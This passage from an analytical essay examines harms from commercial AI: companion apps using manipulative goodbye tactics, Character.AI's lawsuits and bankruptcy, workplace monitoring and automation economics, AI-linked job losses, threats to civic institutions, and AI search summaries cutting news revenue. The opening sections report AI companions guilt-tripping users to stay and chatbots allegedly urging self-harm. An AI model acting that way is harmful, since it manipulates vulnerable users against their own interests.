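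A company would also have a reason to keep the hint subtle. De Freitas (2026) adds in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a later summary of the research, that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they suspect manipulative intent. The bookshop experiment suggested a similar incentive to hide a sales pitch.

Companies may keep using even the rude tactics. The readers could abandon an imaginary app without losing anything, but a devoted Replika user who quits loses a companion that no rival can supply. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, some users reported reactions resembling grief. Companies can also see longer conversations on the same day, while cancellations may come weeks later and for many other reasons.

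However, the tactics in the audit look more like role-play that nobody corrected than a plan to maximise profit. If companies were carefully tuning goodbyes to maximise engagement, fear of missing out should have been the most common tactic, but it appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies. Emotional neglect appeared in 21%, although it kept people for the shortest time and was among the tactics that annoyed them most. Companies may still have been slower to correct these replies because they raised engagement.

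### Relief from loneliness

Companions also help some people. De Freitas and other colleagues found in an earlier study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. In one part of the study, people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day became less lonely over a week. Feeling heard was an important reason that companions eased loneliness.

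A week is too short to show whether people who rely on a companion app later spend more or less time with friends. Still, the finding is a serious objection to banning these apps, especially for people who have nobody else to talk to. It is a weaker defence of manipulative goodbyes, because an app can provide 15 minutes of conversation and then let the person leave. Lonely people may also find it hardest to leave a companion that says it needs them.

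### Lawsuits and new rules

The lawsuits concern much graver harms than keeping users in a conversation longer. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his intimate conversations with the app's chatbots had led to his death. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

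That ruling never led to a verdict. Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits in 2026, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a page on an app maker's website, notes that by 25 October no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The settlements did not determine whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

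States have also sued, including Kentucky, whose Attorney General's Office alleges that Character.AI encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation and psychologically manipulates its users. A less redacted version of the complaint, released in October 2026, quotes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly urged users to starve themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports being unable to reproduce this behaviour after the company added safety measures. That suggests the measures have some effect, though one reporter's test cannot show how reliable they are.

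General-purpose chatbots now face similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of the accusations resemble those Meta had recently settled.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. As in its pricing studies, the FTC did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It did not send orders to the makers of PolyBuzz or Talkie, the two apps with the highest rates in the audit.

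California's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements are:

- A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human.
- It must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
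- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

The law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that rule. The law therefore covers some of the most serious dangers but does not expressly forbid a companion from begging an adult to stay. The EU's ban on manipulative AI probably wouldn't cover ordinary attempts to delay a goodbye either, because it requires significant harm.

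### What changed at Character.AI

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It later added age verification and stricter content filters, replaced models that users liked and put many advertisements in the app, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI is showing what AI enshittification looks like*. Some users complained that the new characters were dull. The restrictions on minors came after lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, so they are poor evidence that the company would have acted without that pressure.

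Character.AI's large audience did not make it profitable. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost it $10 million a month in 2025. Advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month within 13 months but did not close the gap, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023, when it had no revenue. A loss-making company can therefore have a reason to pursue engagement if a growing audience attracts investors.

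Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its users' conversations then became one of the assets it could sell. Forty attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). In November, according to Harrison Dupré, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale and said that 2.1 million user accounts belonged to minors.

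A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million. It will receive the accounts and chat histories of adult users but not those of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

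## Replacing workers and watching them

Employers use AI to spend less on workers or to get more work out of them, and a worker usually can't refuse the software without giving up the job. Acemoglu (2021) argues in *Harms of AI* that such harms come from the way AI is currently developed and used, not from the nature of the technology. In his view, the current approach gives companies and governments more power over workers and citizens. He also wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial. Economists now have much better data on employment than they had then.

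### Why a company pays to watch its staff

Monitoring software can record what people type, which programs they open and where they are. Employers use it to track productivity, protect confidential information, enforce their policies and meet legal obligations, according to *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of the practice. Economic theory suggests that employers may also watch workers closely so that they can pay them less.

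Suppose Tomas processes orders for a wage w, and doing the job properly costs him effort that he values at e. If he shirks, he saves the effort, but the company catches him with probability q and dismisses him. He then earns his outside income b in another job. Working gives him w − e, and shirking gives him (1 − q)w + qb on average. He has reason to work if:

w − e ≥ (1 − q)w + qb

This simplifies to:

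w ≥ b + e/q

The lowest wage at which Tomas has reason to work is therefore his outside income plus a premium, which equals the cost of effort divided by the chance that the company catches him shirking. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used similar reasoning in 1984 to explain why companies may pay more than they need to fill a job. The table assumes an outside income of 100 and an effort cost of 20.

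| Chance of catching a shirker | Lowest wage | Tomas's gain over his outside income, after effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 120 | 0 |

If software raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.8, the wage can fall by 75. The company would therefore pay up to 75 for surveillance, even though it produces nothing, because Tomas works just as hard as before. If the software costs 50, the company gains 25 and Tomas loses 75, so together they are 50 worse off.

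Monitoring can also make a job possible. If Tomas's work were worth only 150 to the company, it would not employ him at 200. With monitoring software that cost 10, the company could pay him 125 and keep 15, and he would be 5 better off than in his other job. Whether monitoring creates value or only moves it from workers to the company depends on whether the job would have existed anyway.

False alarms reduce the saving. If the software also flags Tomas with probability f when he is working properly, he has less to lose by shirking, and the lowest wage becomes b + e/(q − f). If q is 0.8 and f is 0.3, the company has to pay 140 instead of 125, and it also dismisses good workers.

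A company that knew each worker's outside income could go further and offer each one the lowest pay they would accept, much as a shop with enough data could charge Clara the most she would pay. The Federal Trade Commission's October inquiry into personalised prices also covers gig workers' pay, so it may reveal whether any of the companies do this.

### What monitoring does to work and health

So far, the surveillance itself hasn't harmed Tomas. But *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), a paper about an app that records office workers' computer activity, cites research that associates surveillance with lower autonomy and poorer well-being. That association doesn't prove that surveillance causes the harm, because companies may watch people most closely in jobs that were already stressful.

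If monitoring does cause strain, the company bears part of the cost. Suppose monitoring makes the job so unpleasant that Tomas's effort cost rises from 20 to 36. With a 0.8 chance of being caught, he needs a wage of 145, so the company saves 55 instead of 75. It would still gain from software that cost less than 55. Tomas also has this limited protection only if he has another job to go to.

Activity is a poor measure of output in many jobs. A lawyer who spends an hour thinking about one contract clause will register as idle in software that counts keystrokes. *TrustmeWatcher* notes that automatic measures of productivity can diverge from people's own reports, and concludes that neither should substitute for the other. A company that pays or promotes people by such a measure has the same problem as a feed ranked for engagement, because both reward what can be counted.

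The same records can also help workers. The app in *TrustmeWatcher*, a project of two European research institutions, lets people explore their own activity and gives them privacy controls. Its field study had 17 participants, too few to establish much about health, but the design shows that tracking data does not have to go to a manager.

The 2026 review describes cases in which productivity monitoring or the collection of biometric and other sensitive data went beyond its stated purpose or put privacy at serious risk. A newer purpose for collecting workers' data is to train AI. According to *Labor as Capital*, AI firms often ask a client for recordings of its best performers so that a model can copy how they solve problems and talk to customers. The client can then share those skills with its weaker staff, which raises their productivity.

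This use of surveillance does produce something. But a company normally has to keep employing an expert to use her knowledge, and a model trained on her calls reduces that need. She may be helping to weaken her own bargaining position without being paid for it.

Employers could test the effects of monitoring by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of their teams. If it mainly reduces pay, wages should grow more slowly in the monitored teams while output stays much the same. If it mainly makes people more productive, output should rise. Sick leave and resignations would hint at the effect on health.

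### How automation changes the demand for workers

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks, each done by a worker or a machine. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the person who did it. It may also lower costs and prices, so customers buy more and the company needs more people for the remaining tasks. Over time, new tasks may appear that only people can do.

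Suppose a translation agency translates 1,000 manuals a month. Each takes ten hours of work at €20 an hour, and the agency charges what the work costs, €200. AI then takes over four of the ten hours. The table compares the results if the AI costs €19 or €2 for each hour of work it replaces.

| | Before AI | AI at €19 | AI at €2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a manual | €200 | €196 | €128 |
| Human hours per manual | 10 | 6 | 6 |
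| Total human hours if customers spend the same amount as before | 10,000 | 6,122 | 9,375 |
| Total human hours if customers respond more strongly to price | 10,000 | 6,185 | 11,719 |

In the last row, each 1% fall in price raises orders by about 1.5%. The cheap AI then creates more human work than it replaces, because the agency sells almost twice as many manuals. The expensive AI hardly lowers the price and removes nearly 40% of the work in both cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so" because it displaces many workers but saves little.

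New tasks could replace the lost work. For example, customers might begin to pay for trials in which local users follow the translated instructions. If customers still spent the same on manuals, the agency would need about 3,900 hours of this new work to restore employment after adopting the expensive AI, and 625 hours after adopting the cheap AI.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Cheaper AI leads to less displacement because it makes companies expand. The most important factor is how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when they respond weakly and hardly at all when they respond strongly.

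Automation is excessive when the company gains but society as a whole loses. In Tomas's unmonitored job, for example, the company pays him 200, but his work costs society only 120, which is the 100 he could earn elsewhere plus 20 for his effort. If AI can do the job for 150, the company saves 50 by replacing him, but he loses 80. Together they are 30 worse off.

Good monitoring would save Tomas's job if it cost less than 25, because paying him 125 and monitoring him would then be cheaper than paying 150 for AI. But he would gain only 5 from the job, down from 80.

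### The AI layoff trap

One company's automation can also harm other companies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. The following example scales up the paper's illustrative values.

Seven companies sell the same product, and each employs 100 people at €1,000 a week. AI can do any of these jobs for €300 a week, so replacing a worker saves €700. But each job is harder to hand over than the last. Fitting AI into the business costs about €10 a week for the first job, €350 for the 35th and €650 for the 65th.

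A dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or benefits, which leaves a loss of €700 a week. Workers spend half their income on this industry's product, so its sales fall by €350. The seven companies share that loss equally, so the one that dismissed the worker loses €50 and its rivals lose €300 between them.

Each company therefore keeps replacing workers until the €700 saving only just covers the cost of integrating the AI plus its own €50 of lost sales, which happens at 65 workers. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full €350 of lost sales and stop at 35.

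In general, a company replaces the share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its workers, while the best share for all companies together is (s − ℓ)/k. Here s is the saving per worker, N is the number of companies, and k measures how quickly the work becomes harder to automate. The industry loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales per dismissed worker, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the product, and η is the share of the lost wage that they recover.

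The table shows how one company's weekly profit changes compared with an industry in which nobody automates.

| | The other six each replace 35 | The other six each replace 65 |
|---|---|---|
| This company replaces 35 | +€6,125 | −€2,875 |
| This company replaces 65 | +€10,625 | +€1,625 |

Whatever the others do, the company earns €4,500 more by replacing 65 workers. When all seven do so, each makes €1,625 instead of the €6,125 it could have made. The original workers lose far more, since their combined weekly income for each company is €54,500 instead of €75,500. The managers may foresee this and still be unable to avoid it, because a company that holds back alone only makes itself worse off.

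The trap closes only under certain conditions:

- Several companies share the market. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and stop at 35 workers, so more competition makes this harm worse.
- Dismissed workers do not fully recover their income. If they did, the gap would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little.
- Workers spend more of their income on the industry's product than the owners do.
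- Some jobs are too hard to hand over, or AI saves too little. If AI were cheap enough and easy to fit in everywhere, replacing everyone could maximise the companies' joint profit too.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also use the model to compare remedies. A universal basic income would support people's living standards but would not change any company's choice, because everyone would receive it whether or not they had lost a job. A tax on profits would not change it either, since the choice that maximises profit also maximises what is left after the tax. Profit-sharing would help a little. Even if workers received all the profits in the example, companies would replace 61 people instead of 65. Retraining would narrow the gap if it led to better jobs.

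Only a tax on automation closes the gap completely. In the example, the tax would be €300 a week for each replaced worker, which is the loss that the company imposes on its rivals. A government would have to measure how much each company had automated, and companies might move the work abroad.

### How far to trust the model

The model's most doubtful feature is its treatment of lost sales. Each company produces the same amount whether people or machines do the work, so when spending falls, prices fall but output does not. When all seven replace 65 workers, each takes in €22,750 less a week, but its customers also pay €22,750 less for the same goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the companies' loss but not the customers' gain. They acknowledge a related limit, that their measure understates what people gain when AI produces more for each job it takes over. Lower prices would also help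 the workers, though prices would have to fall a long way to make up for a 28% loss of income.

Owners may also spend their extra money in other industries, which would support jobs there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so a model with many industries would show a bigger problem. Which effect is larger depends on who receives the savings and what they do with them, but the main model assumes that owners buy nothing from the industry.

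*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) questions whether companies are trapped in quite this way. In its model, more than one outcome can be stable, and companies may automate because they expect others to. That would leave more room for an agreement, because where holding back is also a stable outcome, companies may need only some assurance that the others will do the same. In the original model, a company gains by breaking any promise to hold back.

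In another extension, reported in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), Takuma Kimura let the chance of finding new work fall as more of the industry automates. By automating, each company then also worsens the prospects of people its rivals have dismissed, which makes the problem harder to escape.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence, using the payroll company ADP's records of between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compares their employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

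They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths while growing by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

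Companies produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs compared with other young workers. *Displacement Is Endogenous* predicts a similar pattern when AI costs nearly as much as a person, because companies then have little reason to dismiss anyone but may still use AI to fill a vacancy. In that model, layoffs account for about 59% of the lost jobs when AI is much cheaper.

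How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic that classify requests to Claude by whether the model does a task for someone or helps them do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly took over tasks, but not where it mostly helped. This fits Acemoglu's view that the direction of the technology matters, but it doesn't show that companies chose automation where help would have been more productive, since some work may be easier to automate.

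Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. When the researchers compared the most and least exposed occupations, young people's employment had grown by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed. Allowing for education cut this difference to 9 points. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which could be due to chance. However, allowing for education may also remove some of AI's effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

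The two groups of occupations had also diverged and then converged again during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Interest rates alone do not explain the gap, because adjusting for them left the 18-point difference almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Other research is similarly mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, including one by Gimbel and colleagues, that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. But they also cite Tucker (2026), who found a pattern like theirs in US government records, and Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. These findings are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change in their employment barely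 affects the total.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28% of the November cuts to AI. The employers citing AI now include insurers and makers of consumer goods as well as technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

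From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is 21% of all the cuts they announced, but less than 0.1% of US jobs. The total number of announced cuts fell by 41%, which probably would not have happened if AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale.

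These figures record what companies say about their plans. A company whose sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, while one that is replacing people may prefer not to mention it. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible check from Challenger and the data firm Lightcast: a company's plan should name the work that AI changes. The count also misses people whom companies never hired, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the effect in reduced hiring.

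The wider job market gives no clear evidence either. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One weak month isn't enough to identify a cause, and companies attributed more of their November layoffs to market and economic conditions than to AI.

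### Whether lower prices and new work make up for the losses

Defenders of automation can point out that machines have taken over tasks for two centuries, and people have generally found other work, often at higher pay. AI is already creating some jobs, since companies need people to build data centres and their power supplies. The translation agency shows how lower prices can also help. On this view, a company that automates for profit also serves its customers, and a tax on automation would make everyone poorer.

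History is less reassuring for individual workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research from 1993 showing that displaced workers suffer large, lasting earnings losses. They also cite David Autor and colleagues (2024), who found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new kinds of work have not always kept pace. New jobs may also go to different people in different places, and a young person who can't find a first job in customer service does not benefit much from a raise for an electrician in another region.

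The most important unknown is how much income people recover. Researchers could follow workers whose jobs AI has taken over, and young people who would once have entered those occupations, and compare their earnings over several years with those of similar people in less exposed work. If they catch up quickly, the layoff trap is weak. Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't wouldn't reliably show whether AI caused the losses, because the adopters may already have been growing faster or struggling. Introducing the same tool to a large company's offices at different times, in random order, would give a more reliable answer for that company.

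Prices and output would help identify so-so automation. Where AI takes over much of the work but customers pay about the same and buy no more, companies are displacing people for little gain. Profits would test for the layoff trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many competing companies are adopting AI at once. In ordinary theory, a technology that cuts costs raises profits, at least at first. If profits fell across one of these industries while its companies laid off large numbers of people, and no recession or new rival could account for the fall, it would be hard to explain without something like the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement has not yet reached the scale or speed this test requires.

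## News, courts and universities under pressure from AI products

Some critics fear that more is lost when universities, courts and newspapers hand work to AI than when a translation agency does, because the public depends on how these institutions reach their conclusions as well as on what they produce. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025, revised June 2026), law professors Hartzog and Silbey make the most sweeping version of this case, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

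### What Hartzog and Silbey mean by an institution

An institution, in this sense, is the set of norms and values that people share across a field such as medicine or education. An organisation is a particular body that puts those norms into practice. Law is an institution, and a county court is an organisation. If people stopped believing that the county court decides cases on their merits, the institution would have decayed, even if the court kept its building, budget and judges.

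Institutions need a purpose, roles that make clear who is responsible for what, and experienced people who pass their skills on to newcomers. They also need independence and legitimacy. A newspaper loses legitimacy if it prints lies as news or never corrects its errors. Institutions adapt slowly, mostly because the people inside them argue about how to do the work.

Hartzog and Silbey borrow the term "affordance" for a property of an object that suggests how to use it. A mug, for example, looks like something to lift. They argue that AI's affordances encourage people to hand over tasks that need skill, automate choices that need deliberation, and turn to a machine instead of one another. Their argument covers systems that predict behaviour or moderate content, as well as chatbots.

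### Expertise, deliberation and isolation

Universities illustrate the argument about expertise. A student who lets a chatbot draft her essays may hand in good work but gets less practice in weighing evidence. Ten years later she may be reviewing other researchers' papers without fully developed judgement. Hartzog and Silbey argue that the university is worse off whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Correct answers still leave people with less practice and less to teach their successors, while mistakes spread unless somebody finds and corrects them.

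The paper cites a 2025 survey in which office workers reported thinking less hard when they used generative AI. Wharton School researchers also discuss their study of what they call "cognitive surrender" to AI in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). Accepting an AI's answers without checking them is a reason to worry about expertise, but it doesn't prove that people's skills decline. To show that, researchers would have to take the tool away and compare people's performance with how they did before they had it.

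The argument about deliberation is clearest in court. In one of the paper's imaginary cases, a judge gives a man convicted of fraud a much longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended. She explains that her AI system avoids bias and balances deterrence, rehabilitation and the other aims of punishment, though nobody knows how. The man can't contest the reasons for his sentence because nobody can tell him what they are, and nobody can tell whether the next similar defendant will be treated the same way. The system must also turn questions such as whether he "takes responsibility" into numbers, although answering them requires judgement.

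The paper also cites a real case in which a Dutch government system falsely accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. The case shows how much damage an automated decision can do when people cannot challenge it, but not how often such failures happen or how often officials would have made similar mistakes without the software.

Isolation is the hardest of the three harms to measure. Hartzog and Silbey mention a study of "workslop", AI-written work that creates extra work for whoever receives it. Of the people who had received it, 54% saw the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. In a separate survey, half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Both studies measured opinions, and a colleague who sent careless work written without AI might have lost just as much respect.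 Only argument supports the further claim that cooler relations at work or school lead to the decay of democracy.

### Perlman's question: compared to what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his summary, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what they are comparing AI-assisted institutions with. They seem to have in mind courts that guarantee accountability, universities devoted to free inquiry and newspapers that act as democracy's watchdog. Perlman replies that these are noble aspirations, but real institutions do not work this way. A fair test would compare a court that uses AI with the same court as it is now, including its delays and the people it fails.

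This objection matters most for people who cannot afford a lawyer. A tenant facing eviction alone may miss the deadline for a reply if she has no help, so a chatbot that gets some of the law wrong should be compared with that outcome rather than with a competent lawyer. Perlman therefore wants to examine each use of AI separately and weigh its benefits against its harm to the institution.

The evidence that AI helps people without lawyers is still thin. A draft paper by Shah and Levy examines their filings in US federal courts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* says the draft offers a hint that AI might be helping them get to court, but notes that Shah and Levy do not conclude this. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI won't make legal outcomes cheaper without reform, partly because the value of legal work often depends on what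 the other side does. If a tenant and her landlord both use AI, and the landlord files three times as many documents, the tenant may be no better off and the judge will have more to read.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the law journal Jotwell, notes that Suffolk has embraced AI enthusiastically and that Perlman had the chatbot Claude help draft his response. Neither fact affects whether Perlman's question is a good one. Horwitz himself objects that the decline began before AI, which he sees as accelerating it. He points to the New York Times in 2020, when reporters objected to how the separate opinion section was run and its editor lost his job. He thinks this showed that people had already stopped respecting the roles and hierarchy that Hartzog and Silbey want to protect.

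If Horwitz is right, falling trust in universities or the press since 2022 is weak evidence about AI's effects, because trust was already falling. But he also offers the best defence of Hartzog and Silbey's alarm, suggesting that their paper be read as a precautionary argument that a catastrophic and irreversible threat justifies action before the evidence is complete. Perlman instead proposes an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, which makes sense if society can undo its mistakes. The disagreement then depends largely on whether a university that has lost its habits of teaching and review could rebuild them.

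The paper answers part of Perlman's objection. It concedes that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time" and claims only that adding AI makes them worse, not that removing it would repair them. This implies the comparison Perlman asks for, between an institution with AI and the same institution without it. But the paper supports that comparison mostly with reasoning and individual cases, so his demand for evidence still stands.

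A second difficulty is the tension between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its more modest remedies. Hartzog and Silbey discussed it in a March 2026 interview with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, according to the summary of the interview in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). In the paper, they call for bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, but not on AI in universities or courts. The interview also covered the case for tools built for a particular institution. If a court could commission software that showed its reasons and left the decision to the judge, the damage would depend on design choices that people can change. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that AI harms institutions "even in its most optimal deployments".

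The AI researcher Gary Marcus admires the paper but would also narrow its claim. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says the paper's argument applies to current approaches, not to every AI one could imagine. He would add "generative" to the title, but that would leave out the predictive systems behind some of the paper's strongest examples, including the Dutch one.

### How much of the argument concerns profit

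Hartzog and Silbey's paper treats profit as a secondary cause. They write that AI's main features do the damage "regardless of whether tech companies intend this destruction". Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarises their view as saying that most of AI's harm occurs when it works exactly as intended. On that view, a free chatbot from a charity would weaken a student's judgement as much as a commercial one. The paper therefore mostly supports the rival claim that the technology itself, rather than profit, is at fault.

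The Dutch authorities, the imaginary judge and many universities in its examples are not businesses either. They may still use AI to save money or time, and a public body with a tight budget can be under as much pressure to do so as a company.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that companies offer their tools cheaply and push them aggressively so that schools and governments come to depend on them early. They also argue that once an AI system seems good enough to replace human judgement, financial pressure encourages organisations to replace people. Commercial incentives may matter most for isolation, since Hartzog and Silbey blame it partly on flattery, which companies can reinforce by training models on users' approval.

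In one example from the paper, providers of commercial legal databases offered law schools cheap access if they trained students to use the databases. Some schools responded by building free public collections of legal information, which suggests that institutions can resist this kind of pressure.

Researchers could separate the effects of the technology from those of the business behind it by giving some university departments a commercial chatbot, others a non-commercial one built on the same model, and others none. The revenue model would not be the cause if students in the first two groups lost skills equally, but it might be if those with the commercial product used it more and learned less.

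### What a news story earns when nobody visits

The paper's pages on journalism focus on how cheap machine-written text drowns out careful reporting, and on AI's inability to show the courage that good reporting takes. AI products also threaten newspapers' business more directly, by using their articles to answer questions so that readers don't need to visit their sites.

Publishers have long had an informal arrangement with search engines such as Google, letting them copy and index their pages in exchange for readers. Those readers saw advertisements, bought subscriptions or followed links to shops that paid the publisher a commission. In 2024, Google began placing summaries called AI Overviews above its US search results. These summaries, like chatbots that search the web, can answer a user's question before the user clicks a link.

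A local paper might spend €3,000 to find out that the town's water company hid bad test results. The table uses invented figures for the 500,000 searches in which the story appears. Each thousand visits brings in €20 from advertisements and one new subscriber, who pays €60.

| | Without AI summaries | With AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the story | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Advertising | €1,000 | €500 |
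| New subscriptions | €3,000 | €1,500 |
| Cost of the reporting | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Profit or loss | +€1,000 | −€1,000 |

The same number of people learn about the water, and sooner. Google can still sell advertisements on the results page. But the paper now loses money on a story that used to pay for itself, so its editor has a reason not to commission another. This also harms people who never read the paper, because the water company has less to fear from hiding its test results.

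Search companies also need fresh reporting, so its decline will eventually hurt them. But each would suffer only part of the harm, and any company that paid for reporting would also help its rivals, whose systems could repeat the same facts. No single company therefore has much reason to keep the local paper in business.

### Measured losses and Google's reply

The Pew Research Center analysed the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. When the results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

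This comparison may overstate the effect. Google shows summaries more often for full questions, whose answers people might have found on the results page anyway. Only 18% of the searches produced a summary, so even if summaries caused the whole difference, they would have reduced overall clicks by about 8%.

That is close to what publishers reported soon afterwards. Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, collected figures from 19 members covering eight weeks in May and June 2025. Visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% from a year earlier, and by 7% for news publishers. The members have an interest in showing a loss, and their visits could have fallen for other reasons. Visits should fall further if Google shows summaries on more searches. In the table, where every search shows one, they fall by half.

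Google rejected Pew's method, calling its searches unrepresentative. In August 2025 Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote that total clicks to websites were relatively stable from a year earlier. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which people do not quickly return to the search page. She published no supporting figures. Even if she was right, news publishers could be losing readers while forums and video sites gained them.

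More valuable visits could make up for some of the lost ones. If the 25,000 people who still visit the local paper's site were twice as likely to subscribe, the paper would sell as many subscriptions as before and make €500 on the story. Google could settle much of this dispute by hiding summaries from a random sample of users and publishing how often users with and without summaries visited news sites.

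Evidence on income is weaker than evidence on clicks, and much of it comes from companies that are suing Google. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, said in its 2025 complaint that its revenue from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024. It blamed the decline on lost visits from Google, but this revenue also depends on what people buy and what commission the shops pay.

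The summaries also spare people from searching through a page full of advertisements for one sentence of information. Nobody owns the facts in a news story, and newspapers have always repeated one another's discoveries. But unlike a company that only summarizes news, a rival newspaper also pays reporters, so it sometimes finds the story first.

### Who pays for the reporting

When readers stop arriving through search, newspapers need another source of money to keep reporting. Readers who go straight to a newspaper's site or app can pay for subscriptions, but this favours well-known national titles over local ones that people find only through search. Donors and governments can also pay, though a newspaper that depends on a government may hesitate to investigate it.

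AI companies can pay news publishers for their work through licences. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. It reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year. Each deal's yearly payments would equal less than 1% of the publisher's annual revenue. That income is useful but far from enough to support a newsroom.

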